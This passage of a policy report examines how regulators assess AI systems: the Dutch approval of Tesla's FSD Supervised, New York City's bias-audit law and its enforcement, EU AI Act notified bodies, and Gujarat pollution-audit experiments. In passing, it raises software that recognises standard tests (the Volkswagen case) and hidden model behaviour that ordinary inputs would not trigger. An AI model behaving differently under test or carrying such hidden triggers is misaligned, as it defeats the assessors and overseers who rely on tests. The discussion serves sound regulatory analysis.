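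The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the episode in 2012. It thought NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation, but was troubled that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly without NASA's help. The council did not expect NHTSA to employ an expert in every relevant technology. It recommended a standing committee of outside specialists in areas such as software and human factors, and a review of the skills NHTSA's defect investigators needed.

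Borrowing experts is a sensible way for an agency to get skills it rarely needs. It works less well before a vehicle goes on sale, because nobody has complained yet and the agency has to recognise for itself that it needs help. It also works less well for neural networks, which experts cannot read the way they can read a throttle program.

### Why Tesla's system needed an exemption

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver assistance system built on neural networks. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, but RDW stresses that the car does not drive itself. The system takes over many driving tasks while the driver remains responsible. Sensors check whether the driver is watching the road and has hands free to take the wheel. If the driver repeatedly ignores the warnings, the system becomes temporarily unavailable.

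UN Regulation 171, which the EU applies, covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Tesla's system departs from the existing rules, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). Similar systems require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, except for some that authorities have approved for hands-off use on motorways. Tesla's system allows hands-off driving on other roads too, and it can adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit.

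The remaining exemptions arise from the way the software works. A conventional system has separate stages for sensing the surroundings, planning a route and moving the controls, and an assessor can test each stage. In an end-to-end system, one large machine-learning model takes in sensor data and produces the driving commands. In their presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW employees Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) give two reasons why such systems may not meet all of Regulation 171. Engineers cannot always hold the model to a specific numerical limit in real traffic, and traditional tests require a system to behave repeatably, which the model may not do.

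Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 provides a way round this. A manufacturer can get approval for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules if it meets three conditions:

- It explains why the technology does not fit the rules.
- It describes the measures that make the technology at least as safe as the rules would.
- It supplies tests and results that prove this.

At first the approval is valid only in the country that granted it. Other member states may recognise it for their own territory, and the Commission can extend it to the whole EU after a committee of national representatives votes on it. Ford used the same route for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

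Without the Article 39 route, rules written for older technology could keep a safer product off the road. But this route demands much more of the assessor. Under an ordinary rule, the assessor compares a measurement with a limit that international experts agreed on, whereas Article 39 requires one authority's staff to decide what "at least as safe" means for a neural network and how much evidence is enough.

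### What RDW did before approving it

RDW describes its assessment in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after questions in the Dutch parliament in June. The assessment took more than 18 months and included more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy city streets, sometimes in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km that cars had driven in Europe with the system.

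Tesla must have supplied the data for most of that distance. Even if RDW's staff had driven at an average of 50 km/h for all 3,000 hours, they would have covered only 150,000 km. RDW checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data, and whether the data were complete, accurate and verifiable. RDW's own data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

In the wider process that Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe, the authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety across the organisation, examines the safety concept, and checks the manufacturer's simulation tools before relying on their results. Track tests and a "driving behaviour exam" on public roads follow, and then a final review of the safety concept.

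RDW did far more than work through a checklist. Its staff took the system onto roads and watched what it did, whereas FDA reviewers do not normally run an AI device on new cases. Road testing is especially valuable after the Volkswagen case, because software that recognises a standard test is less likely to detect a test that resembles an ordinary journey.

RDW says it compared test vehicles using the system with the newest Teslas without it. This is a good comparison because the two groups have similar brakes, tyres and crash-avoidance systems, but the drivers may have differed. Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland. If Tesla's drivers also drove the test vehicles in RDW's comparison, they were probably more alert when supervising the system than an owner would be after six months of uneventful commuting.

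Serious crashes are also too rare to compare over this distance, so RDW must have relied largely on more frequent events, perhaps near misses or moments when the driver had to intervene. It has not published which events it counted or how the two groups compared.

In its April statement, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver. In its June statement, RDW called the system "at least as safe", a slightly weaker claim that matches the legal test and is easier to support.

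### Who assessed the neural network

RDW does not appear to have published how many machine-learning specialists it employs or how many worked on this approval. Its statements mention "data experts" but not their number, qualifications or previous employers. Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch government gazette, lists RDW's hourly rates, including €154 for an ICT specialist and €199 for a technical specialist. These rates suggest that RDW has such staff, but they don't show whether any of them can judge a neural network.

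In a presentation to a Dutch engineering congress, Mark Vroegop of RDW contrasted a "vehicle-centric" assessment, based on technical requirements and a checklist, with a "human-centric" one, in which technology serves people and is explainable, understandable and predictable. An end-to-end network fits the human-centric description poorly, because although RDW can observe that the car stops for cyclists, neither RDW nor Tesla can point to the rule that makes it stop.

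RDW approves about 50,000 vehicles and components a year, and its long experience of testing cars is useful here. A good test driver may notice dangerous driving behavior that a machine-learning specialist would miss. The specialist is more likely to ask whether Tesla used any of the test routes in training, or whether a retrained model might do worse at something the old one handled well. Both kinds of knowledge matter, but the public can see evidence only of RDW's experience with testing cars.

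Software updates make the second kind more important. Gouweleeuw and Mostert list the effect of updates on the exemptions as part of RDW's work after approval. RDW has not said publicly how much of the testing it would repeat for a newly trained model.

### The unpublished evidence

Soon after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent group that campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW nine questions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for the evidence that the system improves safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. It also asks about driving at night, testing in other member states, and whether the system detects when a driver is holding a phone.

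Reuters also asked about the evidence, and RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, replied, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (*Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). RDW's longer explanation in June described the process but not the results. RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval.

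This is a fair reason to withhold Tesla's designs, but a weaker one for withholding a table of how often RDW's own test drivers had to intervene, because a competitor would learn little from the table about how to build the system. American voting-machine laboratories now publish their test reports, and manufacturers still submit machines.

### Tesla's American safety statistics

The dispute grew in June, when Reuters reported that Tesla had sent European regulators safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. In November 2024, Tesla gave RDW a link to its safety report and claimed that greater use of FSD made roads safer. After the approval, it sent Swedish regulators a presentation claiming that Teslas using FSD travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver.

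Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* describes two flaws in Tesla's comparison. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag, but it compared them with an American rate that included much milder crashes. If one crash in three set off an airbag, two equally safe groups of cars would appear to differ by a factor of three. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. Ten of the 11 researchers whom Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing, according to DutchNews' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

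RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and runs its own tests and analyses. It did not tell Reuters whether it had assessed the American figures. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW also denied that Tesla had given it misleading data. The transport minister, Vincent Karremans, supported RDW and refused to reopen the approval.

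RDW's account is plausible. It compared new Teslas with other new Teslas, which avoids the problem with older vehicles, and it used European data. So the American statistics are poor evidence that RDW made a mistake. They may have had more influence in Greece, where a regulator explained the country's plan to approve the system by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a large drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not tell Reuters whether these were Tesla's figures.

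### Drivers who stop paying attention

ETSC's most serious objection is that the better an assistance system seems to work, the less attentively people supervise it. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC argues that monitoring the driver can reduce this effect but not remove it. In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024. Both crashes involved Ford's BlueCruise, which is also approved for motorways in several European countries.

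NHTSA has two investigations into the American version of FSD. One concerns cars that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws, and the other whether the system warns drivers when glare or other conditions degrade its cameras' view. RDW says the two versions are not comparable because European cars run different software. That is a good reason not to apply American crash rates to Dutch roads. But if both versions rely on similar cameras, a weakness in glare could affect both, and RDW has not said how it checked for this.

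Traficom raises the related problem that a driver taking back control must first move their hands to a steering wheel that may already be turning, while still watching the road. At 80 km/h, the car travels about 22 metres in each second this takes. Tesla says in its manual that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres or mistakes, so the driver cannot always wait for a warning.

Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and it was badly wrong. RDW considers the monitoring strict and may have measured drivers' reactions carefully, but its June explanation includes none of the figures ETSC requested on reaction times and on how well the monitoring works. Testing the system with professional drivers would not settle the question, because the risk comes from ordinary drivers who have learned to trust it.

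### Doubts among other regulators

Regulators in other countries had been discussing the system for months before RDW approved it, and Reuters obtained some of their emails through public records requests. Nordic officials wondered how the system would respond to moose. In January, Jukka Juhola of Traficom questioned whether Tesla really meant to let people drive hands-free on icy roads at 80 km/h. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" to learn that the system could exceed the speed limit, and asked whether its name might mislead buyers.

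Other emails praised the system. A Danish regulator wrote that the cars had done very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch one wrote that the system had handled the traffic around the Arc de Triomphe well. Traficom was also positive overall in June. It thought the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, and its remaining questions were about particular conditions, such as slippery roads, overtaking on bends and worn vehicles.

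Tesla pressed for quick decisions. Four days after the Dutch announcement, it asked Swedish officials to approve the system, before regulators had reviewed any documentation. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had encouraged customers to press regulators, and so many wrote in that a Tesla manager apologised to a Norwegian official. There is no good evidence that this pressure changed RDW's findings. In November 2025 RDW expected Tesla to demonstrate in February that the system met the requirements, but RDW did not approve it until April.

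The emails show why recognition by another country is an imperfect second check. A country that accepts the Dutch approval doesn't have to repeat the tests, and a small authority may not be able to. Traficom went through the documents with RDW and Tesla and asked its own questions about Finnish roads. An authority that recognises the approval within weeks is very unlikely to have done the same.

### What 24 million kilometres without an incident can show

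After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of yearly. By mid-June, RDW said, nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without relevant incidents. That is about 600 km per car in just over two months, considerably less than most cars cover, so the total probably includes only distance driven with the system on.

The number sounds large, but serious crashes are rare. If crashes of a given kind happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none over a given distance is e^(-n), where n is the number expected over that distance.

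| Average distance between crashes | Expected in 24 million km | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 24 | Practically zero |
| 10 million km | 2.4 | 9% |
| 50 million km | 0.48 | 62% |
| 200 million km | 0.12 | 89% |

With 95% confidence, the record rules out a system that causes more than about one serious crash per 8 million km. This limit is three divided by the distance driven, a formula statisticians call the rule of three.

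Deaths are much rarer than that. The Netherlands has very roughly one road death for every 200 million km of motor vehicle travel. Cars with this average risk would have an 89% chance of covering 24 million km without a death. If the system tripled the risk, the chance would still be about 70%. The record is therefore almost no evidence of whether the system makes fatal crashes more or less likely.

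The cars would need to drive about 600 million km without a death to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than one per 200 million km. This would take about four and a half years at the pace of spring 2026. A system exactly as safe as the average would usually fail this test, because it would be expected to be involved in three deaths over that distance.

The record has grown since June. San Vicente (2026), in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »*, reports that by the end of November RDW still had not had to act on a relevant incident. If the cars kept up the earlier pace, they had covered about 84 million km by then. That would lower the limit to one serious incident per 28 million km, which is encouraging but still far from 600 million.

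Much also depends on what RDW means by "relevant", which it has not defined publicly. In April a Dutch driver posted a video that appeared to show the system crossing a solid white line. Two months later RDW reported no relevant incidents, so presumably it either did not count such traffic violations or did not accept the video as evidence. The record also depends on the drivers, not just the software. If the system made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and the driver always caught it, there would have been 2,400 mistakes and no crashes. That would be a success for now, but crashes could follow if drivers became less attentive.

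RDW could learn much more from the monthly reports than from a count of zero. Interventions, hard braking and minor collisions are common enough to reveal a difference within months, though the link between minor events and fatal crashes is uncertain. If RDW published these numbers by type of road, alongside figures for the same models without the system, outsiders could check its conclusion without seeing Tesla's code.

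ETSC also points out that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board to examine these systems in use across the continent. The agency that approved the system therefore also judges whether incidents are a reason to reconsider the approval. RDW can require changes or take other measures, but an agency may be slow to conclude that it made a mistake.

### The speed margin and the vote

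When RDW approved the system, a driver could set it to travel up to 50% above the speed limit. This allowed 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street, although the car still adapted to traffic and would not always go that fast. Tesla said the margin was necessary when the system misread a sign or other traffic was moving faster than the limit. Traficom accepted that drivers need some flexibility, but objected that the margin also made deliberate speeding easy.

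Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that in October the German transport ministry backed EU-wide approval on the condition that the margin be reduced to a maximum of 10%, and that Tesla had offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

RDW approved both changes on 3 November at Tesla's request, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The margin now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and other speed-related features are off by default. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that RDW expected no harm to how the car drives, so it left the original approval in place and informed the nine other countries that had accepted it.

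RDW's engineers knew about the 50% margin and accepted it, but officials in other countries judged it differently. The episode is good evidence that a second opinion can improve a product, even after a long and careful first assessment. It lasted nearly seven months, during which drivers in several countries could use the original setting.

Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval by mid-June, and in October Latvia became the tenth country to allow the system. By late November nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands, and Italy was the most populous to begin a rollout, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

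Approval for the whole EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The committee had discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. The Commission postponed the next meeting, at which the committee could vote, from 1 December to 15 December 2026. The committee meets in private, and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has asked for a public discussion first.

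If the Commission authorises the approval, it must also start adapting the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. Other authorities would then have to assess end-to-end driving systems from other companies, and they may not have 18 months to do so or a test track like RDW's.

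## Laws that require AI audits in New York City and the European Union

The Dutch vehicle authority spent 18 months on one AI system and could have refused to approve it. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires much less of assessors. Employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The European Union's AI Act sets far stricter conditions for outside assessors, but it lets makers assess their own systems for most of the kinds of high-risk system it lists.

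### What a New York bias audit measures

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects or rejects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 600 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
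|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.50 |

The ratio is 0.76 for all women and 0.73 for all Black applicants. The auditor has to compare groups by both sex and race to see that the tool selects Black women at half the rate of white men. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

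US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The city also does not require a margin of error. With only 100 Black women in the example, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 0.30 to 0.83.

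An auditor can do all this in a spreadsheet without looking at the software. The ratio is a reasonable way to detect large differences between groups, but it doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that selected applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. The required audit also leaves out age and disability.

### Who may do the audit

The city's rules define independence fairly strictly. Auditors cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They cannot work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a significant financial interest in either. The audit fee does not count as one, so the company that wants a good result can still choose and pay the auditor.

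Neither the law nor the rules require auditors to have accreditation, a licence or any particular training. This matters less than it would for someone assessing a pacemaker, because the arithmetic is easy, but the auditor still has to judge the data. For example, a vendor might remove incomplete applications from the file. If one group abandons the application more often because the tool is hard to use, the ratio may then look good even though every calculation is correct.

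Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law covers their tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the tool's score and an interview equally can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

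Compliance appeared very low in the law's first months, though it may have changed since. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that posted nothing might have had no covered tool or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition.

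### What the state found when it checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective.

The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company can have several. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Because both reviews covered the same companies, the difference is strong evidence that the department missed problems.

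The sample also left out the employers most likely to be a problem, those that should have published an audit and didn't. The department took the 32 companies from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published audits.

The department acknowledged that it had limited technical skill. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it had arranged to get help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but did not consistently use that help when deciding whether the law covered a tool. DLA Piper reports that the department also did not use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews. Lack of expertise therefore explains only part of the failure. Criticising an auditor's data takes some statistical knowledge, but anyone with a list of the requirements can check whether a company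 has posted its results properly.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a good helpline would probably produce few complaints, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone how it treated other applicants.

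### The city's reply and later changes

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

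These refusals weaken the department's first argument. An agency that relies mainly on complaints to find violations, and whose helpline loses most of those complaints, would find few even if violations were common.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It also reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission who became commissioner in early 2026, has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These changes should help the department find violations, but none of them sets qualifications for bias auditors. If the Comptroller repeated the comparison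 with a new sample of companies, the public could see whether the department's reviews had improved.

Connecticut's law on automated employment decisions, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires disclosure to applicants and employees instead of a bias audit. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's own bias tests when someone sues for discrimination. This gives employers a reason to test their tools without requiring anyone to decide who is competent to audit them.

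### What the AI Act requires of assessors

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and make the system accurate and open to human oversight. When the Act requires an outside assessor, the assessor is normally a notified body, as it is for medical devices.

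Article 31 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the rules for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, consult on them, or use them, except for assessed systems that the body needs for its own operations. The body must also have liability insurance and adequate cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because the body may hold a company's training data.

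The body must always have enough technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements. It may use subcontractors if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for their work and needs enough in-house expertise to judge it. Requiring this expertise is a useful safeguard, because a body with no machine-learning engineers could otherwise hire a university laboratory and pass on conclusions that nobody on its staff understood.

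Article 31 is much more demanding than New York's law but less specific than the medical device rules. It does not require a degree, a minimum number of years of experience, or a fixed waiting period for an assessor who has just left an AI company. Medical device assessors must wait three years before assessing a former employer. National authorities in the 27 EU countries therefore have to decide how much knowledge is enough, and they could easily reach different answers.

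### Designation and the challenge procedure

A body applies to the authority in its own country and lists the types of AI system it claims it can assess. It can support the application with an accreditation certificate or other evidence of competence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which then have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate and two months if it does not.

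Two weeks is too short to examine a body's staff in any depth, so in practice the accreditation body and the national authority do most of the checking. The AI Act does not itself provide for joint assessments like those under medical device law. A body that assesses medical devices will still undergo those assessments, but a new company that assesses only face recognition will not.

Under Article 37, the Commission must investigate when there is reason to doubt a designated body's competence, and it can demand the national authority's information about that body. If the Commission finds that the body does not meet the requirements, it asks the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself, after a vote by national representatives.

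This power is useful only if someone notices that the body is weak. Withdrawal would also be disruptive. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), properly issued certificates normally stay valid for nine months after a withdrawal if a national authority confirms there is no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems. If only a few bodies can assess a type of system, there may be no other body with the time or skill to take over.

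### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 determines who does the assessment:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied EU-approved standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system where those standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| System for hiring, education, credit, essential infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The provider |
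| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | Whoever the law on that product requires |
| AI in cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Whoever the law on that product requires, with most of the AI Act not applying directly |

Biometric systems here means systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories based on their physical features, or infer their emotions. If the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

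In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality system, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the way it developed and monitors the AI system matches the documentation. No one else has to review any of this before the system goes on sale.

New York City and the EU treat hiring tools in almost opposite ways. New York's law requires an independent auditor to check one set of ratios, but nothing else about the tool's quality. In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool will have to meet requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight, but no independent assessor has to confirm that it has met them.

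The Commission may extend outside assessment to the self-assessed systems in the third row, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of competent assessors could therefore prevent an extension for years, even if self-assessment works badly.

### A face-recognition system under Annex VII

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that monitors the gates of a football stadium and alerts staff when a banned supporter arrives. Because EU-approved standards are not available, the company must go through the procedure in Annex VII of the Act with a notified body.

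The company can choose any notified body designated for such systems. It submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality system, and declares that it has not made the same application to another body. This makes it harder for a company to apply to several bodies at once and keep the most favourable answer.

The body first decides whether the quality system is adequate. It then examines the documentation for the program, and here it has much stronger powers than an FDA reviewer normally uses:

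1. **Data.** Where this is relevant and necessary for its work, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
2. **Tests.** It may require more evidence or further tests from the company. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
3. **The model.** It may get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary, other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for the request.

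Access to the data could expose faults that a summary doesn't show. Suppose the company reports that the program wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 visitors, or 40 false alarms in a crowd of 40,000. The rate might be 0.05% for nine-tenths of the crowd and 0.55% for the other tenth, perhaps because the training data contained few faces like theirs. That tenth would then account for 22 of the 40 false alarms. An assessor with the test data can calculate each group's rate and check whether the same people appear in both the training and the test images, which would make the program seem more accurate than it is.

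The second power is probably the most valuable, because it lets the body run the program on faces the company has never seen. But under the law's wording, a body does its own testing only if it is dissatisfied with the company's tests, and an assessor who knows little about machine learning is easily satisfied.

The limit on access to the model protects trade secrets. For many questions it does little harm, because an assessor can learn a lot by feeding images into a program and recording the answers. It could matter if the assessor suspected a hidden behaviour that ordinary inputs would not trigger. To get access, the assessor would first have to show that everything else had failed, which takes time and a clear idea of what to look for.

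If the program passes, the certificate lasts for up to four years. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and explain what is wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the program before applying again. The company must report changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the company specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The body also audits the company periodically, and during these audits it may visit the developers and test the program again.

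### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems are not compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The rules for biometrics, hiring and the other listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The main reasons the Omnibus gives are that the technical standards were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

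A system on the market before the rules apply to it will need no assessment unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later. The stadium company could therefore avoid the notified body by lawfully selling one copy in November 2027 and making no significant design changes afterward. That would be hard to keep up for a program that needs regular retraining.

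A body that applies for designation under both the AI Act and a product law can now go through a single application and assessment, if the product law provides for this. Small and medium-sized providers may submit their technical documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This will save these companies money, but assessors may have less to read, even though a small company's face-recognition program can make the same mistakes as a large company's.

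Bodies already designated under product laws may temporarily assess the AI in those products without a separate AI designation, if their existing designation covered the main requirements of Article 31, including knowledge of AI. Many designations are unlikely to show this clearly. For example, the medical device code for stand-alone software covers both conventional programs and neural networks.

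These bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. In a recital, the European Union describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months, so it would end about six months before the product rules apply. The amended article does not specify what happens to a body that applied on time and is still waiting for a decision in August 2028.

The Omnibus also adds a list of codes for AI designations, which improves on the medical device codes. One set identifies the product law or the type of biometric system, and another identifies the technology. The stadium program would need a body with the codes for both remote biometric identification and systems that process images and video. There are separate codes for text, audio and structured data. The list is least detailed for the newest technologies, with one code for all generative AI and another for "other emerging AI technologies",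 including AI agents.

Machinery has moved to the group of products where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Omnibus lists the parts of the Act that the new requirements must reflect, such as risk management, quality systems and incident reporting, but the list omits Article 31, which contains the staffing rule for assessors. A body that assesses an AI safety system in an industrial robot may therefore never have to meet that rule. A separate proposal would move medical devices in the same way, with the same effect on a larger group of assessors.

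For other products, the Omnibus confirms that adding AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. The manufacturer may still assess its own product against standards if the product's own law allows this and the standards also cover the AI requirements.

One change lets the Commission choose the assessor for AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or form part of a very large online platform. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider now applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can end the arrangement immediately if the body does the work inadequately. The provider still pays the body but can no longer replace it, so the body has less reason to please the provider. The change will cover few systems, because regulated products are excluded and the providers of most other systems may assess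 themselves.

### Standards, guidance and the shortage of assessors

In July 2026 the Omnibus cited delays in setting up conformity assessment, but it did not name the countries responsible or count the bodies already designated. The Commission must publish a list of designated bodies and what each may assess, so progress will be easy to follow. Progress could be slow, judging by medical devices, for which the EU had only 39 notified bodies under its current rules nearly six years after adopting them.

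There is little detailed guidance on what an AI assessor must know. The European Commission has planned guidelines on the competences and designation of conformity assessment bodies under the Act. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a non-binding European technical report that identifies gaps in existing certification schemes. A standard for assessments under the Act, prEN 18285, is in preparation. VDE, a German technical association, expects it to set out the stages of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement. Assessors will still need to be able to judge that evidence, as they do with the notified bodies' questionnaire for medical AI. ISO/IEC 42006 already covers auditors of AI management systems, but not assessors of products.

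The delay in product standards also affects how many assessors Europe needs. Without approved standards, every provider of a new biometric system must use a notified body. Once standards are approved, a provider that applies them fully can assess itself. Demand for notified bodies could therefore peak in December 2027, when there may be fewest of them.

Team-NB, the medical device bodies' association, warned in 2025 that detailed qualification rules for AI assessors would make the shortage worse. The concern is reasonable, because few people have years of experience in both machine learning and the assessment of regulated products. If the rules required both from every assessor, a capable team of an engineer and an experienced auditor might not qualify. Products, including some that are safer than what people use now, would then wait for certificates. Team-NB's members also have an interest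 in less detailed rules, since they would have to hire the additional specialists.

The case for strict designation standards is that a weak body does damage outside its own country, because companies with poor systems can seek out the least expert body in the EU, as they could with medical devices. Refusing a designation is also much easier than withdrawing one after companies depend on the body's certificates.

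On balance, the case for strict entry requirements is stronger. Instead of long lists of degrees and years of service, an authority could require a pilot evaluation, as the EU's scheme for high-security chips does, and give the applicant's team a real face-recognition program and the data behind it. This would admit a good engineer with an unusual career and exclude an experienced auditor who cannot spot a biased test set. The authority would need its own machine-learning specialists to judge the result, and would compete for them with the bodies it assesses.

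## Which staffing and accreditation arrangements help assessors find defects

Nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing ways of staffing or accrediting software assessors. The closest measurements come from pollution audits, medical device plants and supplier factories. They are useful because the researchers could check the assessors' work against other evidence, such as a second set of readings or later recalls.

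### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the plant chose the auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

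Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
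- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but only 41% met it in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting better auditors.

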